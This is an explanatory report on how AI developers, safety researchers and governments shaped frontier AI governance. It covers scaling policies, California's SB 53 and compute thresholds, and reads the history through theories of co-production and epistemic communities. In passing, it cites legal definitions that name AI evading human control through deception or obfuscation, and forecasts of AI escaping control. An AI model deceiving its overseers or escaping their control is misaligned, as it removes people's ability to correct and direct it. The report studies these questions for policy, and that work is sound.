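# How AI Developers, Safety Researchers and Governments Made Frontier AI Governance Together

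## Developers, safety researchers and governments: who they are and what is in dispute

Frontier AI governance is the body of promises, tests and laws that applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of its rules began as company documents. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2023) described the policy as a series of "technical and organizational protocols" for managing the risks of increasingly capable AI, and hoped that policymakers would draw on it. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments obtained a promise from sixteen companies to publish similar documents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, then made such documents compulsory for the largest developers from 1 January 2026. It defines them as "documented technical and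 organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks".

California's SB 53 adopted wording from Anthropic's policy but not all of its substance. In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) was concerned with disasters on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California's legislators set a far lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Anthropic had also committed to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. SB 53 doesn't require developers to make that commitment, but they must publish their thresholds and safeguards and then follow what they have published.

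### Four terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's copy, uses a definition of this kind, and the models it covers change as the technology advances. Companies need to know before training whether a law will apply, so California's legislators set numerical thresholds. A frontier model there is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning, and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. Because fixed thresholds become outdated, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

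A scaling policy is a developer's own published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive described the structure as "if-then". If a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, the company will not deploy it or train a more powerful one until certain safeguards are in place. Many developers call their version a safety framework, and some researchers prefer "frontier safety policy". This report uses "frontier framework" only for the document that a law requires.

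Whether the "if" is met depends on an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. To judge biological risk, testers might ask the model a set of specialist questions, or have experts spend days trying to get weapon instructions from it. If these tests are too easy to pass, the safeguards in the "then" half never take effect, however strict they are.

Last, a voluntary commitment is a public promise that no regulator can enforce as law. Companies have a mixed record of keeping such promises. Four developers agreed at the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, to open their systems for testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of them had yet to give the British government's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Companies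 did better on the Seoul promise to publish safety policies. Sixteen made that promise at first and four joined later, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve of the twenty with published policies.

### Three groups with porous edges

The developers are the companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each has its own scaling policy and its own terms for risk. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) lists Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's High and Critical risk gates and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, and finds that they all govern decisions inside one company and mostly don't address coordination between companies.

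The safety community consists of researchers, funders and organisations concerned about severe harm from advanced AI. Some of the researchers work at developers, and others work at outside organisations. METR, a non-profit that began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center, evaluates models. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) studies policy, while Encode and the Secure AI Project campaign for legislation. Not everyone who studies harm from AI belongs to this community. In August 2023 the AI Now Institute and two other civil society organisations published a plan called *Zero Trust AI Governance*, which put consumer protection and competition law first and left much less to the companies' discretion. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes that plan as in some ways a reply to proposals from AI companies and industry groups. Governments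 could therefore draw on more than one group of outside experts.

The United Kingdom convened the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul. The European Union wrote a code of practice under its AI Act. California passed the first state law on frontier AI, and New York and Illinois followed. The US federal government has mostly preferred voluntary arrangements since it changed its policy in 2025.

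Narayanan and colleagues sort their proposals by sector but warn that the sectors' members "may overlap". The UK government's press release from Seoul, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, illustrates this overlap. In it, ministers, company executives and safety researchers, including Beth Barnes of METR and Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, all praise the same text. It identifies Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher, as safety adviser to xAI, one of the signatories, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Cuéllar also co-wrote, with Ziosi (2026), *Trust but Verify*, a report on how California should carry out SB 53, and Anthropic has announced that he will become its first Chief Global Affairs Officer.

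### Timeline, 2023 to November 2026

- 19 September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first scaling policy.
- 1 November 2023: Amodei presents it to governments at the Bletchley summit.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a more demanding frontier AI bill.
- July 2025: The European Union publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models.
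- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: New York enacts the RAISE Act, its own frontier AI law, and President Trump issues an executive order against state AI laws.
- 1 January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- September 2026: The White House and leading AI companies agree a voluntary Accord on Super Intelligence.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win majorities in both houses of Congress.
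- 18 November 2026: California publishes recommendations for further AI safety legislation.

The December 2025 order left the state laws in place, since overriding them generally takes an act of Congress, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. By October 2026 three states had enacted laws based on published safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's guide for businesses, *United States*.

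It is unclear what Congress will do. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but it also reports that incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI that might take over their jurisdiction. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) covers California's new recommendations, which are meant to fill the federal gap in the meantime.

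### The dispute

No one seriously denies that safety researchers helped at several of these steps, but people disagree about whether they did so as independent experts or as partners. An independent expert advises from outside and would give the same advice even if the companies hated it, while a partner shares the work and has a stake in keeping the arrangement going.

METR's role can be described in two ways: a small research group's idea became law in two years, or a company and its advisers drafted the template for that company's own regulation. The 2025 edition of METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, dates the idea of such policies to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic largely agrees, having thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired its policy and for helping to design the evaluations. Governments then asked other companies to adopt similar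 policies, and METR's founder welcomed the result. California's legislators justified SB 53 partly by finding that the major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

Amodei was open about the second possibility. He told the governments at Bletchley that scaling policies were no substitute for regulation "but rather a prototype for it". He added that he did not want Anthropic's text written literally into law, and that governments should take the best elements from several companies and build testing and auditing regimes with real oversight. The British government was already advocating the approach, and Anthropic said it was "heartened" by this in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on its safety practices.

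A related disagreement is about what it shows that so many governments reached similar conclusions. Zhang and colleagues compare European, American and Chinese instruments and see jurisdictions "independently reaching similar conclusions" about catastrophic risks and how to manage them. How much this agreement counts as evidence depends on who was advising whom. If the governments reached their conclusions independently, the agreement is a reason to think the conclusions are sound. But if the European and American rules were all based on a few company policies from 2023, the agreement adds little support beyond what those policies already provided.

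### Why the answer matters for trust

California's law leaves the content of a framework largely to the developer. Ziosi and her co-authors, whose report GovAI also published, call this approach "trust but verify". Because the companies hold much of the technical expertise, they design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. Ordinary readers of a framework cannot check those claims themselves, because the models sit on the company's servers and the company may redact trade secrets and security details. They have to rely on someone else's judgement that the thresholds are sensible and the tests hard enough. Approval from the researchers who shaped those standards counts as outside evidence if they were independent, but if they were the developers' partners, it is closer to a careful self-assessment and the government's checks matter more.

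A rule's origin does not settle its quality, since interested parties sometimes write good rules and disinterested experts sometimes write useless ones. In many fields, one could ignore who wrote a rule and judge it by its results. That is hard to do here because these laws exist to prevent disasters that have not yet happened. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts on a proposed federal law, reports that no incident the leading developers had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. A few years without such a disaster would not show that the rules are good, because the same could happen by luck under bad rules.

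Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that borrows language from California's laws and would override some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Under the draft, the government could stop a model only if the Commerce Department persuaded a federal judge to order it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three rival proposals from members of Congress. Each would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Legislators choosing between these proposals will hear from safety researchers and need to know how far they can rely on that testimony.

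### Three readings

On the first reading, the researchers acted as independent experts. They identified the dangers and devised the tests by their own methods. Governments relied on them because they were short of technical staff, and developers went along because the arguments were good or because governments pressed them. If this is right, there should be cases where the researchers stood by advice that went against the developers' interests, and the researchers' money and access to models should not depend on the developers' goodwill. In support of this reading, the California Legislature's *SB 53* analysis lists the bill's official sponsors as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, none of which is a developer. However, an evaluator can hardly test an unreleased model unless its owner agrees, which counts against this reading.

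On the partnership reading, developers and researchers were sincere when they thanked each other. Developers had the models, researchers had the methods, and both feared severe harm. They worked out the rules together before governments added legal force. This account does not require anyone to have acted in bad faith. If it is right, we would expect shared wording, people moving between the two groups, and rules that bind developers but stay within what they could accept. Almost any evidence can be made to fit this account, but it would be hard to defend if researchers had regularly backed laws that developers united to oppose, or if developers had dropped the researchers' work as soon as it became expensive.

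Regulatory capture is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove. It means that an industry, through its own efforts, shifts regulation from serving the public interest to serving the industry's. To prove it, a critic has to identify a rule that would have served the public better and show that the industry's efforts prevented it. Showing that a researcher once worked for a developer is not enough. The obvious place to look is the difference between the vetoed SB 1047 and the law that replaced it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports in *SB 53* (2025) that Newsom convened an expert working group after his veto to craft a policy framework for frontier models, so a critic has to examine what those experts recommended as well as what companies lobbied for. A subtler form, cultural capture, works through shared identity, status and relationships,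 and needs no bribes, jobs or threats. The people it affects may sincerely believe that they are independent.

These readings may apply to different people or different years. A group could work with a developer on designing evaluations and oppose it over a bill, and a partnership that began on equal terms could turn into capture as the companies grew richer. A single fact usually doesn't settle which reading is right. When a researcher takes a job at a developer, a defender of independent expertise sees a company hiring someone who knows the subject, while a critic sees a reward. Deciding between them requires knowing what the researcher recommended before the job was a possibility and whether the advice changed afterwards.

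## Co-production: what the idea claims and how it applies to frontier AI

Independent expertise, partnership and capture all describe how people behaved once the category of "frontier model" existed. In early 2023 no law contained that category. Someone had to propose it, choose a way to measure it and decide who would be responsible for it. Scholars in science and technology studies, which examines how research and society affect each other, call this kind of joint creation co-production.

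### Jasanoff's claim

Sheila Jasanoff argues in *States of Knowledge* (2004), a volume of case studies she edited, that the ways people know and represent the world are "inseparable from the ways in which we choose to live in it". Each depends on the other. A government can't tax income until it can measure it, and knowledge needs social support, such as laboratories, funders, trusted witnesses and agreed standards of proof. *Co-production*, a page on Jasanoff's website, adds that societies form their ideas of what is true and what is right at the same time.

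Co-production goes beyond the familiar point that politics influences science. It also differs from the claim that scientific facts are "socially constructed", a phrase Jasanoff avoids because it treats society as the cause and leaves society unexplained. Interests, markets and states also have histories. For example, a company may have no interest in where a legal line falls until someone proposes the line.

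Research on co-production has two strands. The constitutive strand deals with how new things become stable enough for people to name and govern them. Clark Miller's chapter in the volume applies this idea to the climate. In 1941 the US Department of Agriculture described the climate of a place as the build-up of its daily weather, and as late as 1983 the National Academy of Sciences preferred to treat rising carbon dioxide as many local problems. Computer models of the whole atmosphere let scientists picture one global climate, which gave governments a reason to set up a global climate panel in 1988.

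The interactional strand deals with conflicts between rival claims to knowledge when people already have settled ideas about what is science and what is politics. Its model is a study by the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer of a quarrel in seventeenth-century England, in which Thomas Hobbes rejected Robert Boyle's belief that experiments with his air pump could establish facts. Shapin and Schaffer argue that the two men were also disputing whose word should carry authority in a country recovering from political upheaval.

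Across both strands, Jasanoff finds the same four pathways. People make identities when they settle who counts as an expert, a patient or a research subject. They make institutions, which certify knowledge, preserve it and turn it into routine. They make discourses, the vocabularies that let people discuss a new problem, often adapted from law or medicine. They also make representations, such as maps, counts and models, which give a simplified picture of the world to people who will act on it.

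### One animal, two ways of counting

In her chapter on the African elephant, Charis Thompson traces all four pathways through a single dispute. CITES, a 1973 treaty on trade in endangered species, forbids commercial trade in species listed in Appendix I and allows it under permit for those in Appendix II. The African elephant was listed in Appendix II in 1976. The following year Iain Douglas-Hamilton, a researcher living in East Africa, sent questionnaires to wardens and scientists across the continent. The replies ranged from proper counts to outright guesses, and he concluded that elephants were in trouble over vast areas. Ian Parker, who favoured the southern African practice of managing herds and selling some of their products, attacked the survey as bad science. At a meeting in 1981 he claimed that over 90 per cent of elephant populations either could sustain the current level of killing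 or were of unknown status.

Better counting seemed to be the remedy, and for a while the evidence went against Parker. Aerial surveys, rising ivory prices and shrinking tusks all pointed to decline. In 1989 the treaty's members voted 76 to 11 to move the elephant to Appendix I, over the opposition of eight southern African countries. The dispute soon returned because the two sides had never agreed on what they were counting. East African researchers and Western campaigners were counting a species, while southern African governments were counting their own herds, which they believed they managed well.

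Treating the herds separately required both new scientific methods and new politics. Surveyors began to grade each count by method and reliability. Scientists tried to use the chemistry of ivory to identify which population it came from, which seemed to work in southern Africa but failed in the east. African governments met before the 1997 conference and agreed on conditions for reopening trade. Delegates then moved the elephants of Botswana, Namibia and Zimbabwe to Appendix II, with Japan as the only permitted buyer of their ivory. By then the treaty covered elephants as a set of regional populations, and African states had replaced Western campaigners as their main spokesmen. According to Thompson, the scientific and political changes depended on each other.

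### What co-production is not

The term has an older, separate meaning in the study of public services. The political economist Elinor Ostrom used it for services that citizens help to provide, as when residents plan, build and maintain their street's sewers alongside the public utility. She was concerned with who contributes to a service. In her sense, a developer that lends engineers and an unreleased model to a government test is co-producing, even if the test doesn't change anyone's idea of what makes a model dangerous.

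Jasanoff herself draws a related distinction between "weak" and "strong" co-production in an interview, Future Earth's *'To be inclusive, you need more voices'*. In the weak kind, people sit round a table to make knowledge that they will later trust because they helped to make it. In the strong kind, they also build a picture of the world as they want it to be. A workshop of developers, officials and academics is automatically weak co-production, but whether it is also strong depends on what comes out of it.

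Self-regulation and co-regulation are narrower ideas than co-production because they concern only who writes the rules and who enforces them. Under self-regulation an industry does both, as Anthropic did with its 2023 policy. Under co-regulation a government imposes the duty and industry fills in much of the detail, which is close to how California's SB 53 works. Lobbying is narrower still, since it is an attempt to move an official decision in one's own favour. A lobbyist might fight over whether a threshold should be higher or lower, while a student of co-production asks why there is a threshold at all, why the law states it in computing operations, and why it falls on the company that trains a model instead of the hospital or bank that uses it. All of these processes happened at once in frontier AI.

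### How "frontier model" became a legal category

Shevlane and colleagues had already used the word "frontier" in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023. They defined frontier models as those that were close to or above the average capability of the most capable existing models, and that also differed from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. This definition suits researchers deciding what to test. Two months later, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the word in a legal proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They defined a frontier model as a very capable foundation model that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten the public on a large scale. Foundation models are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.

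The word "could" matters because it lets regulators act before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. The definition also leaves out narrow systems, even very dangerous ones. Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that proposed over 40,000 toxic molecules, and they would leave such tools to more targeted rules. Some of them preferred a definition that covers any project aiming at new and broad capabilities, so that a regulator would not have to assess the danger before knowing whether the law applied.

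Anderljung and colleagues base their case for regulating developers on three problems. Dangerous abilities can appear without warning, in training or after release. Safeguards on a released model can fail against determined users. Models also spread when people publish, steal or reproduce them, often within a year or two. If they are right, a regulator who watches only hospitals, banks and power stations will miss some of the worst cases, because the harm may come from a user nobody foresaw. The company planning the training run is much easier to find in advance. Many AI rules and proposals of the time concentrated on risky uses. Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulating developers as well, through safety standards, disclosure to regulators, and enforcement that might extend to licences.

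The paper had 24 authors. Four listed OpenAI as an affiliation, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere For AI, the research arm of another developer. A ninth had worked on it as an OpenAI contractor. Four listed GovAI, and others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. A note on contributions credits three people with the writing, research and convening: Markus Anderljung of GovAI, and Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe of OpenAI. The note adds that contributors' employers did not necessarily endorse the text. Still, people from inside and outside industry drafted the paper together, rather than outside experts handing industry a finished idea or industry hiring experts to polish its own.

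They acknowledged that regulators of advanced technology need expertise, and that because "the frontier is often occupied by private companies" the resulting rules may favour industry at society's expense. They recommended institutions able to challenge private influence, and detailed input from academia and civil society before anyone began to implement the proposals. They also said that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The first American rule to use their example figure followed in less than four months, which left little time for that wider input.

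#### From a danger to a number

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too loose for a statute. In an appendix, they looked for something a regulator could check before training starts. The simplest candidate was training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it from the training plan with a common rule of thumb, multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 10^26, operations.

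The paper offers that figure as an example, not a firm recommendation. It was perhaps more compute than anyone had yet used on a model, and the paper estimated that it would cost close to $100 million or more. A regulator could presume that a foundation model above this threshold might be dangerous, while small companies and academics working below it could be certain that the law would not apply to them.

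They acknowledged the threshold's weaknesses. If training methods become twice as efficient, 5 × 10^25 operations will produce a model as capable as one that previously took 10^26, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. Someone could also take an openly released model from just below the threshold and train it further. They suggested that the threshold could fall automatically as methods improved, much as governments adjust sums of money for inflation.

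| Text | Name of the category | Technical line | Who must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Frontier AI model | 10^26 operations, as an example | Developers, under proposed standards |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Dual-use foundation model | Over 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Companies training such models or intending to, through reports to the federal government |
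| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model with systemic risk | Over 10^25 operations creates a presumption | Providers that place the model on the EU market |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning | Developers, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue |

The first two rows are closely linked. The definition of a dual-use foundation model in President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 listed three dangers: weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, powerful cyberattacks, and the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". In July, Anderljung and colleagues had given the last of these as one of their four examples, in the same words except for "and" in place of "or". Both texts may draw on a third, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The White House also made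 its own choices, leaving out the paper's example of personalised disinformation and requiring reports where the paper had discussed licences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European threshold has more mixed origins. The European Parliament was already drafting rules for foundation models before July 2023. Anderljung and colleagues cite its draft and say they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" so that readers would not confuse their category with the European one. The EU's threshold is also ten times lower than the American one. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at around 2 × 10^25 operations, so the European threshold covered it, while the American threshold probably covered no existing model. The European threshold is also more flexible, because a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate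 models below the threshold or change the threshold itself. But both thresholds use the same unit of measurement, and the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which is the idea behind "frontier".

California brought back the word "frontier" in SB 53. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, two figures that Anderljung and colleagues had also paired. SB 53 kept the operations threshold and dropped the cost threshold. It addressed part of the further-training problem by counting fine-tuning, and it addressed improving methods through the annual review, but it did not adopt a threshold that falls by formula.

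### The four pathways in this case

The new identity is the "frontier developer". Under SB 53, a company becomes one when it begins a large enough training run, even if it has not yet sold anything or harmed anyone. The category also gave safety researchers outside the companies a job that hardly existed before. Anderljung and colleagues wanted outside auditors and red-teamers, specialists who attack a system to find its flaws, to examine models before release. This work is regulatory science, research that helps regulators make decisions.

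California's Department of Technology and the European Commission then became responsible for keeping the threshold's definitions current as the technology changes. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to estimate training compute, and on how much further training makes someone who modifies a model its legal provider. The guidelines are the best evidence that law also influenced technical practice. Engineers once estimated compute mainly to plan budgets and predict performance, but a company near the threshold now has good reason to count operations the way the Commission prefers.

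In discourse, the word "frontier" marks out both the models that need regulating and the place where the knowledge about them is, which "high-risk" or "large-scale" would not do. Anderljung and colleagues noted that companies were at that frontier. People who work there therefore sound like the natural authorities on how to govern it. The word also separates possible future disasters from harms that AI systems already cause. Anderljung and colleagues called these existing harms urgent and wanted their proposal to complement work on them, but a law on frontier models can pass without addressing them.

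The most important representation was probably a chart, reproduced by Anderljung and colleagues, of the compute used to train notable AI systems over the years. Each step on its compute axis multiplies the amount, so very different systems appear as points on one rising slope, and a round power of ten looks like an obvious threshold. Jasanoff discusses the political scientist James Scott, who showed how planners simplify people and land to make them "legible", meaning easy to count and control. Compute makes AI models legible in this sense. It leaves out other factors, such as better data, better algorithms and tools that users attach after release, all of which Anderljung and colleagues had named as sources of new capability.

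### Does the idea hide power?

The partners did not have similar influence, although the prefix "co-" suggests they did. Developers owned the models and knew what training them involved. None of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with a consumer, labour or civil rights organisation. An account of the threshold as a happy collaboration could leave out the absence of these groups.

Jasanoff would call that bad work by her own standards. She faults Bruno Latour, the French sociologist who introduced the term co-production, for describing networks of people and things without asking who wins and who loses in them. She also argues that power operates as much by excluding alternatives as by promoting a favourite. This defends Jasanoff well, but not everyone who borrows the term. It also means that anyone using the idea here has to look at the categories that lost. AI Now's *Zero Trust AI Governance*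 came out only a month after the frontier paper. If lawmakers had started from its concern with consumers and competition, they might have regulated any company with market power or a harmful product, regardless of what its models had cost to train.

Who benefited from the category that was adopted is less clear than it seems. A threshold above every existing model places little burden on developers when it takes effect. But it applies to the largest companies and spares their small rivals, whereas the usual complaint about regulatory capture is that incumbents impose burdens on newcomers. Licensing would fit that complaint better, and Anderljung and colleagues warned that it could concentrate power in the licensed firms, but American lawmakers didn't adopt it.

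### Does it say whether an arrangement is good?

Jasanoff claims less for co-production than some of her readers do. She thinks it suits interpretation better than intervention. In her view, critics can use it to recover choices that people later forget were choices, which is easiest while a category is still new. That helps critics see what to judge, but their standard of judgement has to come from somewhere else. Thompson plainly prefers the elephant regime of 1997 to that of 1989 because she thinks poor countries should not bear the burden of an animal that rich countries want to save. A reader can accept her whole history and reject that reason, or accept the reason and reject the history.

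The frontier category also needs to be judged by outside standards. Anderljung and colleagues cite work on legal definitions, by which a good definition is neither too broad nor too narrow, and is precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. A compute threshold does well on precision and practicability. It does badly on breadth, and gets worse each year because methods improve while the number stays fixed. Someone who cares most about democratic control would instead ask whether people outside the industry can change the threshold, which they formally can in Europe and California.

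### Could any evidence count against it?

The most damaging complaint is that co-production fits every possible outcome. The term applies if governments adopt the researchers' category, and also if they ignore the researchers and invent another category with somebody else. Jasanoff half concedes the point when she writes that the framework "begs for illustration rather than proof". She describes it as an idiom for interpreting events rather than a theory with lawlike predictions. But she is wary of explanations that cover everything, and quotes the biologist Richard Lewontin: "Everything is not effectively connected to everything." She answers that the four pathways direct attention to particular mechanisms, and so to questions that other social scientists tend not to ask.

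That justifies a research programme, but a verdict on frontier AI needs a claim that could turn out false. One such claim is that the technical work of developers and safety researchers, and the legal authority of particular governments, shaped each other in producing the frontier category.

The claim about this group of researchers would fail if drafting records showed that the thresholds had unrelated origins, for example that White House staff had taken 10^26 from earlier work on export controls for chips, or that European negotiators had settled on 10^25 from their own technical advice. Jasanoff's general idea would still stand, since officials and their own advisers can also co-produce a category. The matching numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone could consult the same public estimates of training compute, and people looking for a round figure above the largest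 known model will arrive at 10^26 independently. The near-identical wording on deception and obfuscation is harder to explain that way.

Influence in only one direction would also count against co-production. The researchers admitted that their definition was not ready for law, and each government then changed it, which suggests that governments were not simply copying a finished definition, as in ordinary expert advice. The paper also came out before any of the thresholds became law, which suggests that officials did not pick the category first and find researchers to justify it afterwards.

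Finally, the category might have changed nothing. The revocation of Biden's order partly tested this, since it removed the first legal rule to use the 10^26 line. California's legislators used the same line again that year, along with the researchers' term for it. The co-production reading is therefore well supported for the American threshold but only partly supported for the European one. A separate legislative history can explain the European threshold's different name and perhaps its lower number, but less easily its use of the same unit.

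## The AI safety community as a body of experts

The researchers who helped define the frontier model were asking governments to trust their judgement, mostly about machines nobody had built yet. Governments have relied on experts in this way before, including on the ozone layer and nuclear weapons. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) called such groups epistemic communities in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*. These are networks of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Members can come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project to which they apply their skills.

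Officials who don't understand a danger can't easily say what their own interests are, so they ask specialists, who explain the causes, rule out some options and sometimes help to write the policy. Specialists who then win posts in ministries or international secretariats can make their views outlast the crisis. Haas recognised that some officials ask in bad faith, because they want backing for a decision they have already made and someone to blame if it fails.

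He also distinguished these experts from interest groups by how they would respond to contrary evidence. If evidence undermined their beliefs about causes, the experts would withdraw from the policy debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. In the dispute over whaling, for example, he separated the scientists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners.

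### How well the four criteria fit

The AI safety community best fits the description of a body of experts in its shared values. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller trace much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority. Not every safety researcher belongs to the movement, but almost all want to avert severe harm from AI.

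Members of the AI safety community generally believe that very capable AI could escape human control or help people kill on a large scale, but they disagree about what would prevent it. Roytburg and Miller describe two founding figures who differ on this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that researchers must learn to align such systems with human aims in advance. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and lead to human extinction. Someone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument has little reason to support a scaling policy, which lets training continue once the safeguards are ready.

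Splits like this don't disqualify the community as a body of experts. Adler's *The emergence of cooperation* (1992) found that the American experts behind nuclear arms control were several factions with common ground against shared rivals, and they still played a key part in spreading the idea abroad. It would be more worrying if safety researchers agreed only because they had copied each other. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 of them to answer from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others. This was a sensible precaution, because if ten people repeat a respected colleague's estimate, there is still only one independent estimate.

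The community is weakest on shared standards of validity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many researchers publish first on LessWrong, a web forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Discussion there is quick and detailed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in frontier AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers for signs of rigour. Nine discussed their limitations substantially, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim. This suggests that few people go back to check published claims, though the sample is tiny, one person coded it, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication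 of itself.

Haas required only that members of an expert community agree among themselves on how to test claims, and he doubted that outsiders could apply those tests. That standard is enough for a scholar explaining how experts gained influence, but a legislator deciding whether to believe them needs tests that outsiders can use.

The last criterion, a common policy project, fits the community well from 2023 onward. Many members worked on evaluations, scaling policies and laws that require published frameworks. Members who want development to stop altogether have the same worry as the others but do not share this policy project.

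### Experts on the developers' payroll

Many members of this community work for the companies whose models they assess. The four criteria don't exclude them, because the criteria concern what people believe, not who employs them. But Haas wrote that when people in different countries work together on a shared policy agenda without material interests binding them, this strongly suggests an epistemic community that crosses borders. Developers' staff have salaries and often shares at stake. When a safety researcher at a developer says that the company's safeguards are adequate, either sincere belief or self-interest could explain the statement.

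The withdrawal test doesn't separate the two easily. An employee who decided that the field had exaggerated the danger, or that the employer should stop, might have to give up a career as well as the argument. The test also requires contrary evidence, which is rarely available for forecasts about systems that don't yet exist. A narrower claim, such as that a particular model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, can turn out false within months. How researchers respond when that happens is better evidence of their independence than their views on the distant future.

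There is little precedent to go on. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most research on the subject had looked narrowly at groups of scientists. Haas and his contributors did apply a looser label, "epistemic-like", to bank regulators and to the economists who planned the post-war economic settlement, two groups that fell short of the definition of an epistemic community. The looser label suits the safety community as a whole, though its members outside the developers come closer to the full definition.

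### How the community makes knowledge

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina studied how people in a field come to know things. In *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) she compared particle physicists with molecular biologists. The physicists worked in collaborations of hundreds and spent years studying the errors of their own detectors. The biologists worked at their own benches and, when an experiment failed, tended to vary the procedure until something worked. The two groups had different habits, tools and ideas of a good result, and she called each such set an epistemic culture.

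Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues applied this idea in a qualitative study, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that, to see who did AI safety work, they began in 2022 by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four areas in which the community recruits people and produces knowledge. CITP, the technology policy centre at Princeton where they worked, lists these as online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

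Online community-building combines web forums with career advice. A student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, find the forums, take advice on jobs, join a technology company and keep reading the forums. Forecasters put dates and probabilities on their beliefs about future systems, which helps people decide what is urgent. Research papers treat the dangers of these systems as technical problems. Ahmed told Overthink that much of this research appears online without peer review and that people build on each other's work very quickly. Prize competitions attract newcomers and show which questions funders care about.

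Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that several overlapping communities have merged into one, and that its ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. Its members have spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which keeps their ideas in the debate. An official who consults one expert from each kind of organisation may therefore be consulting three members of the same community.

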